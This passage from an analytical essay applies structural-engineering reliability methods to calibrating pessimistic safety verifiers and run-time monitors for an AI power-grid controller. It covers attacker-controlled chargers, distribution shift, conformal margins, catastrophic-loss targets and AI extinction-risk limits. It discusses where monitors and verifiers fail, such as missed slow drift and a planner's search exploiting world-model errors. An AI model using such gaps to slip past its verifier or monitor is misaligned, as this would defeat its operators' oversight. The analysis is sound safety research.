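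| Share of chargers the attacker controls | Reserve needed above average demand |
|---|---|
| None | 4 MW |
| 10% | 21 MW |
| 50% | 90 MW |
| All | 175 MW |

Random variations mostly cancel out, but an attacker can make all the chargers they control act together. A verifier that assumes the attacker controls every charger will demand more than 40 times the reserve needed for random variation and will refuse many plans that would have been safe. The estimate for random variation is too low, however, because real drivers also plug in at similar times.

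Choosing a row in this table raises the calibration problem again. A target failure probability doesn't determine the choice, because the attacker's share isn't a random quantity with a known distribution. Evidence about attackers' capabilities can help, and capabilities are easier to investigate than intentions. For example, if the largest manufacturer supplies 30% of the chargers, one malicious software update could reach 30% of them, which would require about 56 megawatts. But this figure assumes that nobody will compromise two manufacturers at once, just as the building standard assumes the loss of one column at a time.

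*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) combines random variation and worst-case attack in a similar way for learned predictors. The user defines a region around each ordinary case, containing everything an attacker could turn it into, such as a traffic sign with a sticker on it. The adversarial risk is the probability that the region around a random case contains at least one point that the model gets wrong. The method bounds this risk from the training data alone, without knowledge of their distribution. The user has to choose the region's size, and enlarging it can only increase the risk. The bound also assumes that the ordinary cases are drawn independently from one source, which would not hold if a planner picked the case itself.

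Designers can sometimes enforce a limit on the set instead of estimating one. Stewart notes that access control and perimeter security determine how close a vehicle bomb can get to a building. On the grid, a hardware limit on how many chargers can switch on within a minute would restrict every attacker who cannot tamper with the hardware, no matter what they know. A limit on the size of the AI's own orders would work the same way.

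An engineer can set such a limit for a truck by measuring how close it can get to a wall. Limits on what a planner might discover are much harder to set, because nobody can measure how many errors in a world model a more capable planner would find.

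## Does calibration hold when the world changes?

A safety factor can become too small even if nobody attacks the structure. The committee set the factor using records of past wind, snow and building use, so the factor gives the intended reliability only while future loads resemble those in the records. An AI controller adds a difficulty that buildings don't have, because its own actions help change the conditions it was calibrated for.

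### What a calibrated factor covers

Under EN 1990, as Formichi presents it, design to the Eurocodes provides the required reliability for "structures within the scope of this document". Engineers may use EN 1990 only as guidance outside that scope, according to JRC's *Eurocode*.

Widening the scope of a code or model takes new work. *EN 1991 "Eurocode 1"* (Malakatas, Stacy and Ricciardelli, 2025) describes the revision of the Eurocode for loads. The committee added an alternative wind model to cover masts and chimneys up to 300 metres tall. A new part on waves and currents excludes tsunamis and coastal structures that mainly control floods or erosion. A grid model would need similar limits, such as a maximum number of car chargers.

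Load records also go out of date. A characteristic snow or wind load usually comes from 40 to 50 years of measurements. Analysts assume a stationary climate, in which a storm of a given size is equally likely every year. Most of the climatic data behind the current Eurocodes are about 20 years old, according to *Implication of climate changes on design of structures*.

### Climate change and the building codes

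Croce, Formichi and Landi (2019), in *Climate Change*, calculated how a changing climate affects a structure that carries snow loads near Borghi, in northern Italy. They assumed that the structure loses 9.25% of its strength over 50 years, a rate they chose so that β would be exactly 3.8 at the end of that period in an unchanging climate. They then replaced the constant snow loads with loads based on climate projections.

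| Climate | β after 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | Years for which β stays at 3.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 50 |
| Medium emissions | 3.41 | 1 in 3,100 | 30 |
| High emissions | 3.12 | 1 in 1,100 | 20 |

The failure probability rises about 4.5 times with medium emissions and 12 times with high emissions. Croce and colleagues warn that these figures depend on the study's assumptions and do not generalise. Designing for the highest projected snow load, about 23% above the old value, would have kept the structure reliable enough for 100 years. In the simulations, that peak falls in 1971–2010, which ended before the study appeared. So in this case the bigger problem was an outdated baseline, which newer measurements could have corrected.

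The same study projects that in 2031–2070, characteristic wind speeds will stay within 5% of their old values across more than 90% of both Italy and Germany, but extreme rainfall will increase strongly in large parts of both countries. Heavier rain can worsen floods and wash soil away from bridge foundations faster.

Old safety factors can become too low even when a load falls. Köhler and Sørensen (2024), in *Codification and load combination factors*, note that the Eurocode calibration ignores climate change. They show simulations for Denmark in which the characteristic snow load falls by about 30% but its relative scatter grows. Suppose the load on the beam designed for a β of 3.8 fell this way, with the standard deviation of its logarithm rising from 0.30 to 0.40. Existing beams would become safer, with a β of about 4.3. But if the committee lowered the snow map by 30% and kept the old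 safety factors, new beams would have a β of about 3.5 and fail almost four times as often as intended. The committee would have to recalculate the factors as well as the map.

Code writers know about the problem. JCSS's *Consensus Statement* (2025) warns that structures built now will most likely fail to meet society's expectations near the end of their service lives, 50 to 150 years from now.

The wind maps in ASCE 7, the US load standard, still use only historical data, according to *Do the ASCE 7 wind speed maps include the effects of climate* from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations. The 2028 edition is due to add an optional chapter on future conditions for designers and owners. NIST's *Resilient Infrastructure and Future Hazard Impacts* also sets 2028 as its goal for future wind provisions.

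JRC has stated that the second generation of Eurocodes will take climate change into account. But Malakatas and colleagues list changes for snow and wind that concern matters such as roof shapes, sheltered areas and tall masts, and none of them allows for a future climate. That allowance would have to come mainly from each country's own climate maps. Polo Lopez, Tsionis and colleagues (2025) discuss how to draw these maps, and JRC's *Climate change adaptation* (2025), which announces their report, calls for common statistical methods and types of data.

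### An AI system changes its own surroundings

A building has almost no effect on the weather, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. They therefore want designers to assume that distribution shift will occur, meaning that the conditions in which a model is used will differ from those in which it was fitted or tested. In their example, a self-driving car completes a million test miles safely, and then human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The test result may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed.

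Something similar could happen on the grid. The 50,000 car chargers in the earlier example needed a reserve of only 4 megawatts because their random variations mostly cancelled out. Suppose the AI controller starts sending price signals and charging apps respond. Each charger is still on half the time, but the correlation between any two is now 1%. This makes the spread of total demand about 22 times as large. If total demand still follows a bell curve, a β of 4.8 requires about 84 megawatts in reserve. This change would not require an attack on the grid, and it could not have been detected in data from before the price signals.

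AI also changes much faster than codes. The first generation of EN 1990 dates from 2002, and Formichi dates the second to 2027. BSI, the British standards body, will withdraw the old generation in March 2028, after a transition of about five years, according to its *Eurocode. Basis of structural and geotechnical design*. Google released four AI models in seven weeks in autumn 2026.

A grid operator can keep one controller for years instead of installing each new model, but it has no control over the AI systems other people use to trade electricity, run charging apps or look for weaknesses in the grid.

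Some parts of the world model stay accurate for longer, though. A new AI release doesn't change how much current a power line can carry. The operator could keep the physical part of the model for years and refit the part about people and AI systems every month, much as a country can update its snow map without rewriting the rules for steel. But the Danish example shows that the pessimism may need recalibrating too.

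### Setting the margin from recent errors

Conformal prediction can recalibrate continuously. Suppose an operator wants a margin around the demand forecast that misses the true demand on at most a share r of evenings. The operator sorts the last n forecast errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − r), rounded up, as the margin. With 19 past evenings and r = 5%, the margin is the largest error so far.

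If the next evening is exchangeable with the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Therefore

P(the margin covers the true demand) ≥ 1 − r

This guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, which is an advantage over the engineers' method, but it requires a lot of data. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 past evenings, or 274 years. With fewer evenings, no finite margin has the guarantee, and a verifier that required it would have to refuse every plan.

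Shift weakens the guarantee by a fixed amount. Let d be the largest change in the probability of any event between the old conditions and the new ones. If the evenings are independent, coverage is then at least

1 − r − d

If d is 1%, a target miss rate of 5% becomes a guarantee of 6%, which is tolerable, but a target of 1 in 100,000 becomes a guarantee of about 1 in 100, which is a thousand times worse. A shift of this size is also easy to overlook. If it consists of a new kind of evening that occurs 1% of the time, the operator needs about 300 evenings for a 95% chance of seeing one.

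Statisticians have developed variants of calibration for shifting data. One applies when only the mix of situations has changed, such as when hot evenings have become more common but forecast errors on hot evenings behave as before. The operator gives more weight to past evenings of the kinds that are now more common. This restores the full guarantee if the operator knows how much more common each kind has become. It can't help with situations that have never occurred, because there are no past errors to weight.

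When conditions drift gradually, the operator should give recent evenings more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in 2023 that the loss of coverage depends on how far each past evening's distribution is from today's, with each distance weighted in the same way. If conditions move by 0.01 percentage points per evening, a 95% margin based on the last 19 evenings loses only about 0.2 percentage points of coverage. But a margin that fails on only 1 in 100,000 evenings would still need centuries of data, and the oldest data would be almost irrelevant to today's grid.

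Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data change. After each evening, it adjusts the working miss rate:

rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γ(r − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the margin failed to cover the true demand and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next margin. Over a long enough period, the share of misses approaches r however the data change.

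That guarantee covers the long-run average but not any particular evening, and the method widens its margin only after a miss. With r at 1 in 100,000 and γ at 0.05, a single miss pushes the working rate below zero, which makes the margin infinite. The verifier then rejects every plan for about 100,000 evenings, or 274 years, and the average meets the target only because the controller does nothing during that time.

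Conformal methods therefore suit errors that are frequent and do little harm, such as those in demand forecasts. They could keep a grid model's demand forecasts calibrated as conditions change, but they can't guarantee a very low probability of blackouts.

The Bayesian bound behind the plausibility cutoff doesn't require exchangeability, so it can still hold under shift, but only if one of the theories considered describes the true process, including how it changes. That condition is hard to meet, because someone has to think of the change and allowing for it can require a much lower cutoff. For example, "The chargers will start to act together at some point in the next ten years" covers about 3,650 theories, one for each day they could start. If these theories share their prior weight equally, the cutoff must be 3,650 times lower than for a single theory with the same total weight.

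### Can a monitor catch the shift in time?

Designers can watch for signs that the world model no longer fits instead of predicting every change. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such run-time monitoring, with a backup system that takes over when observations contradict the model. For a self-driving car, they suggest giving the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions. Otherwise, a shift that invalidates the main model could invalidate the backup's too. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode.

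Under Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA, the monitor would concentrate on the claims that the safety proof relies on. This seems sensible, since a power grid produces too many readings to treat every oddity as an alarm. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, goes further and proposes that verification should continuously calibrate the model against the environment. When the safety margin shrinks, the verifier would reject risky updates and direct the agent to collect more data. This is a research agenda rather than a working system, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error often assume fixed data distributions or a fully explored environment.

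How quickly a monitor detects a shift depends on how often the relevant data arrive. If the average forecast error moves by half a standard deviation, it takes about 36 evenings for the change to reach three standard errors, a common alarm threshold. Changes in the rate of rare failures take much longer to detect. Suppose the chance that a line fails on a given evening rises from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 20,000. A monitor covering one line would record its first failure after 55 years on average. Pooling data helps a great deal. If the same change affects 1,000 lines, a monitor covering all of them would record a failure about every 20 evenings instead of every 500.

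Some shifts cause harm as soon as they become visible. On the first evening that the 50,000 chargers respond together, demand has about a 41% chance of exceeding the old 4-megawatt reserve. The monitor would probably detect the change that evening, but the blackout could happen then too.

A monitor also has no data on actions that the AI has never taken. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model's training data did not include the forklifts that use it. Observations would reveal the error only once the robot was there. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the route as uncertified, a scope limit like those in a building code.

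A monitor can miss slow drift if the operator keeps refitting the model and the monitor compares new data only with the latest version. With monthly refits, for example, each month's data may look normal even though the grid has moved far from the conditions under which the verifier approved the controller. The monitor should therefore also compare new data with the model used for the original certificate. *Towards Safe World Models* also warns that errors can persist through updates, so refitting may not remove them.

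Under EN 1990, engineers choosing a reliability level should similarly consider whether a structure gives warning before it fails, as a ductile one does, or breaks suddenly, as a brittle one does. Designers of an AI gatekeeper could rely on monitoring to handle shifts that build up over weeks. For shifts that can cause a blackout on the first evening, they would need to build enough pessimism into the model beforehand or set a fixed limit on what the controller can do.

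## Can a target be set when the possible harm has no known limit?

The worst failure of an AI system might do far more harm than the collapse of any building, and nobody knows how much more. Cost-benefit analysis can still set a target with little difficulty when the possible loss is very large, but it has trouble when part of the risk would remain no matter how much was spent.

### What a millionfold larger loss does to the target

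Let I be the benefit of a project, C_D the spending on safety, C_F the cost of failure and P_F its probability. A failure also forfeits the benefit, so Sørensen writes the expected benefit as

I(1 − P_F) − C_D − C_F P_F = I − C_D − (I + C_F)P_F

The simplest assumption about safety spending is that each extra pound reduces the failure probability by the same proportion:

P_F = exp(−kC_D)

Here k measures how effective the spending is. Spending should rise until the last pound saves exactly one pound of expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to C_D to zero gives k(I + C_F)P_F = 1, so

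best P_F = 1 / (k(I + C_F))

best C_D = ln(k(I + C_F)) / k

Suppose every £10 million spent on a grid controller makes it ten times less likely to fail, and a failure would cost £1 billion. The best failure probability is then about 1 in 230, and the best spending is £24 million. If a failure would instead cost £1 quadrillion, roughly ten years of the world's economic output, the best failure probability falls a millionfold, to 1 in 230 million, but the best spending rises only to £84 million. The remaining expected loss is £4.3 million in both cases, so even with the larger loss, the controller is worth running if its benefit exceeds £88 million.

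Similarly, the beam designed for a β of 3.8 would have to be about 2.4 times as strong to be a million times less likely to fail, if the lognormal curves are still accurate at such low probabilities.

Much depends on the exponential assumption, though. If doubling the spending only cut the failure probability to a quarter, a loss a million times larger would justify spending a hundred times as much, and the optimal failure probability would be only ten thousand times lower. For a pessimistic world model, much of C_D would be the value of useful plans that the verifier refuses. Nobody has measured how fast that value grows with pessimism, but in the exploding-bandit experiment a guarantee eliminated most of the agent's useful work.

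### A floor that no margin removes

Suppose the world model could also be wrong in some way that extra pessimism doesn't cover. This adds a floor p₀ to the failure probability:

P_F ≈ p₀ + exp(−kC_D)

The best spending stays the same, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, makes this point about gross human error. The best design depends only on how fast the failure probability changes with strength, so engineers choosing a design can ignore errors whose chance of causing failure doesn't depend on strength.

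The operator can ignore errors that pessimism cannot reduce when choosing how pessimistic to make the model, but not when deciding whether to deploy the controller. These errors put a floor, p₀, under the probability of failure, which lowers the expected benefit by p₀(I + C_F). If the loss is £1 quadrillion and the floor is 1 in a million, the reduction is £1 billion. More pessimism would hardly help, because the part of the risk that it can reduce is already only 1 in 230 million. The controller is therefore worth running only if its benefit exceeds about £1.1 billion.

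Leaving the AI switched off may not be safe either. If human operators would run some risk of the same catastrophe, only the difference between the two floors counts against using the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for model error implies a floor of this kind. If the chance of error is 1 in a million at each step, the floor could be as high as 10% for a year of grid control. Widening the set of possible worlds lowers that figure only for errors that somebody thought to include.

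### How often safety arguments are wrong

A published risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

The overall probability of catastrophe is at least the chance that a safety report is seriously flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

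Flaws seem to be at least that common. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

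Their main example is particle colliders, which some critics feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion per year, but the argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

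Ord and colleagues answer several objections:

- Uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. They reply that an estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room below it.
- No argument can remove all doubt about itself. They agree, but point out that independent arguments can shrink the doubt. The black-hole study for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva combined three, so that each would still apply if the previous one failed.
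- The reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.
- Their own argument might be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, the report's 1 in a billion should still become about 1 in 10 million.

These replies are good, but they still rely on a guess for P(X | not A). A value of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high for a collider, because most mistakes in a safety argument don't mean the machine is dangerous. It may be too low for an AI planner, because the planner's search tends to find the model's errors.

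The argument does rule out taking extremely small probabilities at face value. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such an estimate is far larger.

### When the loss has no bound

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers losses without a limit. In the standard welfare formula, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises to infinity as consumption approaches zero. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution whose spread analysts know, the expected value of an extra unit is still finite, because the probability of worse outcomes falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises.

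But analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a fatter tail where probabilities fall only as a power of the distance from the centre. The harm grows exponentially with that distance, faster than the probabilities fall, so its expected value is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite. Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem".

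The beam shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If engineers estimate the spread of ln R − ln Q from only 20 observations, a calculated β of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 14,000. At a calculated β of 7, the correction raises the failure probability by a factor of more than 300,000. The expected loss stays finite only because the loss from a collapsed beam is limited.

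To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value society puts on its own survival. Nobody knows that value, and the answer depends heavily on it. If it is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the welfare formula is unrealistic because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. He also argues that the infinite result requires very fat tails or very strong risk aversion, and finds that past collapses in consumption don't have fat enough tails. Finally, he objects that the theorem doesn't include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect the decision about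 what to do, however much harm they caused.

*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) answers the last objection by adding a policy to the model. Under common assumptions about climate damage, expected welfare can still be infinitely bad if the measure of risk aversion exceeds 1.5, and Weitzman considers a value of 2 plausible. But Millner accepts the objection to the welfare formula. Other formulas give finite answers, but they require someone to decide how bad a catastrophe is. Averaging people's views may not settle this. Millner shows that society's combined valuation can be unbounded even when every individual's is bounded, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total.

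An infinite C_F can't give a usable target for an AI system, because it makes the target failure probability zero, which no system can meet. If not deploying the system also leaves some chance of catastrophe, then deploying and not deploying both have an infinite expected loss, and the formula can't rank them. A committee could still prefer whichever option made catastrophe less likely, but it wouldn't need a calibrated target for that.

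### How engineers treat extreme consequences

Engineers face a milder version of this problem with dams and reactors. The JCSS table of targets only goes up to major bridges and hospitals. When a failure could do more harm than that, designers need a full cost-benefit analysis, which requires putting a price on reducing the risk to life.

One source of that price is the life quality index, L = g^w × e^(1−w), where g is yearly economic output per person, e is life expectancy and w is the share of life spent working, about 1/8. A safety measure is worth its cost if it raises L. With w = 1/8, society can spend up to 7% of its income on a 1% gain in life expectancy before L falls. If yearly income is $40,000 per person and life expectancy is 80 years, one extra day of life expectancy is worth about $10 a year per person.

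Köhler lists the resulting amounts that a society should be willing to pay to save one more life. At a 3% interest rate, they are about $2.8 million in the United States, $712,000 in Brazil and $48,000 in Mali. These differences would be hard to defend for an AI failure that crossed borders. The index also describes small changes in risk, and applying it to extinction gives an amount nobody could pay. At the U.S. figure, 8 billion lives would be worth nearly 200 years of world output.

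A societal risk curve sets a maximum frequency for each size of accident, so it doesn't require a price on the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention such curves as a way for society to mandate a level of safety for AI. The US Bureau of Reclamation has one for dams, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), which collects safety targets from many industries. Part of the dam curve keeps the expected number of deaths per year constant, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer.

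If such a curve allowed 10 deaths at 1 in 10,000 per year, it would allow 1,000 deaths at 1 in a million, and the death of all 8 billion people at 1 in 8 trillion. The line is easy to extend that far, but it would be hard to show that a system meets it, because the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would be far larger than 1 in 8 trillion.

Regulators also need a point at which to stop requiring lower risk. According to the US National Academies, society normally imposes no rules on risks below about 1 in 10 million per year. Calculated failure rates for buildings, bridges and dams lie between that level and 1 in 1,000. In this range, engineers weigh each further reduction against its cost, usually aiming to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". However, a 1 in 10 million annual risk of human extinction would mean an expected 800 deaths per year, which is hard to call negligible.

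### Numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed a numerical limit for catastrophic AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, reportedly suggests an extinction risk of at most 1 in 100 million per year. The only source found for this is an unsigned web guide, *Understanding AI Extinction Risk*, which says he takes the figure from the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid. Ord and colleagues cite 1 in a billion for large asteroid impacts, so the benchmark is uncertain by a factor of ten.

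The engineering limits below come from Zamalloa-Chion's collection.

| Event | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|
| Damage to a nuclear reactor's core (international advisory target) | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| Large release of radioactivity (same source) | 1 in 1 million per year |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| Human extinction from AI (attributed to Russell) | 1 in 100 million per year |

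Russell's figure is only 100 times stricter than the limit for a large radioactive release. It allows an expected 80 deaths per year, 80,000 times as many as the dam curve above allows. Neither calculation counts future generations, and Ord and colleagues think their loss may be the greatest part of the harm.

Current estimates of the risk are much higher than any of these limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Even a 10% chance spread over 50 years is about 1 in 500 per year, about 200,000 times Russell's limit.

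Other proposals give the form of a limit but leave the number open. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than Y percentage points. They consider this more principled than a limit on what a model can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. In the group's worked example, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses as a scenario, this regime reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40% (a β of 0.25 in the engineers' terms).

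AI developers tend not to set their limits as probabilities. For example, one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario.

The case against numerical limits is serious. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, while developers of general-purpose AI cannot. The European Union's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also finds little stable consensus and adds that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management. Zamalloa-Chion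 worries that regulators who demand tiny probabilities will get fake ones, backed by clever arguments, and considers abundant caution more important than precise estimates.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities. Risk managers often have only contested expert estimates, and they still have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that a tiny chance of a huge enough disaster could forbid almost anything. It replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

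Both sides seem partly right. If credible estimates of the risk are around 10% and the limit is 1 in 100 million, even a rough method is enough to show that the system fails. Certifying that a system meets the limit would require more precision than anyone has. A numerical limit can therefore justify stopping a dangerous project long before estimates are precise enough to justify approving a safe one.

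### Treating harm as a yes-or-no event

Dalrymple and colleagues don't allow a safety specification to include an unbounded score for the state of the world. They want specifications that can be fully satisfied, because an AI that could always raise its score would be under constant pressure to optimise further. A specification about a yes-or-no event, such as a blackout, meets this requirement because the verifier only has to bound the event's probability.

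This removes C_F from the verifier's calculation, but whoever sets the limit still has to consider C_F. Suppose one plan has a 1 in 200,000 chance of cutting off 1,000 homes for an hour, and another has a 1 in 300,000 chance of cutting off 10 million homes for a month. A verifier that only counts blackouts rates the second plan as safer.

Designers can add thresholds, for example a limit of 1 in 100,000 for any blackout and 1 in 100 million for one that affects more than a million homes. The second plan then fails. With enough thresholds, the specification becomes a stepped societal risk curve. But the highest step has no upper end, so a limit on events that kill more than a million people applies equally to just over a million deaths and to human extinction. Choosing that limit again raises the question of how bad the worst outcome could be.

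For some systems, the harm in the highest step is bounded. A controller that can only switch power stations in one region, behind hardware limits that it can't change, can do only so much damage. Its designers can estimate C_F and use the cost-benefit formula. For a general-purpose AI system that can act anywhere, designers would have to choose the limit for the highest step without that estimate, and the floor p₀ might exceed any limit that the public would accept.

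## How could anyone tell whether a verifier is too pessimistic or too lenient?

Even if designers have chosen a degree of pessimism to meet a publicly agreed limit, ordinary operation gives the grid operator little evidence of whether they chose well. When the verifier refuses to let the controller shut a gas plant, nobody learns whether shutting it would have caused a blackout. When the verifier allows the shutdown, the operator sees the result, but severe harm should be so rare that there are almost no cases to count.

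| | The action is safe | The action would do severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts it | Operator sees that nothing happens | Operator sees the harm, but too rarely to estimate a rate |
| Verifier refuses it | Nobody sees the outcome | Nobody sees the outcome |

Only safe, accepted actions produce plenty of data, and these data do little to distinguish a good verifier from a bad one. If a lenient verifier accepts a plan each evening that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a blackout, the risk is 20 times the limit of 1 in 100,000. There is still a 93% chance that a year will pass without a blackout.

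Seeing the outcomes of refused plans would be of limited help. A plan with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a blackout should be refused under this limit, but it would almost always end well, so the operator would learn very little about the risk from a single outcome.

### How engineers check their margins

Structural engineers have a similar problem, because a building with far too much steel stands up just as well as one with enough. They solve part of it by checking the inputs to the calculation separately.

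Specimen tests can reveal errors in both directions. If 5% of steel specimens should be weaker than the characteristic value, a laboratory that breaks 1,000 of them should find about 50 weaker ones. Finding 100 would mean the value is too high, and finding 10 would mean it is needlessly low.

Proof loading tests a finished structure. Engineers put heavy weights or vehicles on a bridge in steps, measure how far it bends, and stop if the readings suggest damage. The test can show whether a structure that was refused approval would have held, which the refusal would otherwise leave unknown. If an old bridge fails a strength calculation but carries the test load easily, the calculation was probably too pessimistic.

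Vrouwenvelder calls the proof load "the ultimate test" but advises engineers to consider carefully what remains uncertain afterwards. For the beam designed for a β of 3.8, a proof load equal to the characteristic strength would break 5% of properly made beams, but it would lower the survivors' yearly failure probability only from about 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 31,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about next winter's load, and the test doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

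The same test is very good at finding gross errors. If a builder's mistake halves the median strength, the beam has about a 4% chance of failing each year, and the proof load would break more than 99% of such beams. So proof loading is most useful for catching the mistakes that the calibrated probability leaves out.

Inspections of old structures provide weaker but cheaper evidence. Engineers use Bayes' rule to update the failure probability, allowing for cracks that the inspector misses and for measurement error, since a crack measured at 3 millimetres may be 2 or 4. In one of Vrouwenvelder's examples, an inspection after ten years gives a disappointing result, a crack in a steel structure. The reliability index rises at first, because the inspection has removed some uncertainty, and later falls below the original forecast. He also recommends working out beforehand which result would change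 a decision and how likely that result is, to avoid paying for an inspection that couldn't change the decision.

When a structure collapses, investigators can look for the cause and may find that a rule was too lenient. No comparable event draws attention to a rule that is too strict.

Sometimes a shortage shows whether a safety factor is too pessimistic by forcing engineers to try a lower one. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, recounts that the British safety factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0 in the early 20th century. In 1939, with steel scarce, the British standards body cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower factors reasonable, and the code settled on 1.7 for both. A few years of experience could have exposed a gross mistake, but probably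 not a modest increase in a very small failure probability.

### Hidden safety in building codes

Teichgräber's main subject is hidden safety, the part of a structure's safety that the code's calculation doesn't show. He defines it by comparing the structure's failure probability under the code's models with its failure probability under ideal models. Ideal models contain only the natural randomness of loads and materials, with no error or deliberate caution. Nobody has them, so his case studies use models more detailed than the code's.

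The first study replaced the Eurocode's wind model with local wind records and wind-tunnel tests. This lowered the required strength by 38% on average, but the average yearly failure probability became 4.2 times as high. An extra safety factor of 1.20 on the wind load restored the original reliability and still left a saving of 30%. Designers could save material without losing safety because the detailed model let them put strength where a structure needed it.

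More accurate models therefore make structures less safe by removing hidden caution, but also safer by reducing error. For the part of the wind model that allows for a structure's size and vibration, the reduction in error mattered more, and the failure probability fell by 20%.

The gap was much larger for traffic. Teichgräber designed 27 variants of a concrete motorway bridge, once with the Eurocode's traffic loads and once with loads from a simulation based on measured German traffic. The simulation-based bridges needed 29% less steel. When he assessed both sets with the simulated traffic, the Eurocode bridges' failure probabilities were lower by an average of 6.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 6 million), and some were 10⁻¹⁷.

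A figure like that is notional, because Teichgräber compared models with other models rather than with collapsed bridges. He stresses that the results are sensitive to the accuracy he assumed for each model, and for two of the four parts of the Eurocode wind model he found no data to support that assumption. Even so, the studies show that a code can contain a lot of pessimism that its users don't know about.

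They also suggest that improving an AI world model could make the verifier more lenient. Suppose a team replaces a crude grid model with a more accurate one and keeps the same cutoff for plausible theories. The crude model's errors may have been adding caution that nobody had recorded, and the more accurate model would remove it.

### How a good average can hide dangerous errors

In a simulated world, experimenters know the true risk of every action, so they can check a verifier's estimates directly. Bengio and colleagues did this with the ten-armed exploding bandit. They let the agent pick arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no refusals and no deaths, and recorded how often the guardrail's harm estimate was higher than the true probability.

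For a given plausibility cutoff α, the theory guarantees an overestimate with probability at least

1 − α / (prior weight of the true theory)

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee is 1 − 1,024α. This is about 99% at α = 0.00001 and 49% at α = 0.0005, and the guarantee disappears once α exceeds about 0.001. In the experiment, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than the guarantee required at larger values of α.

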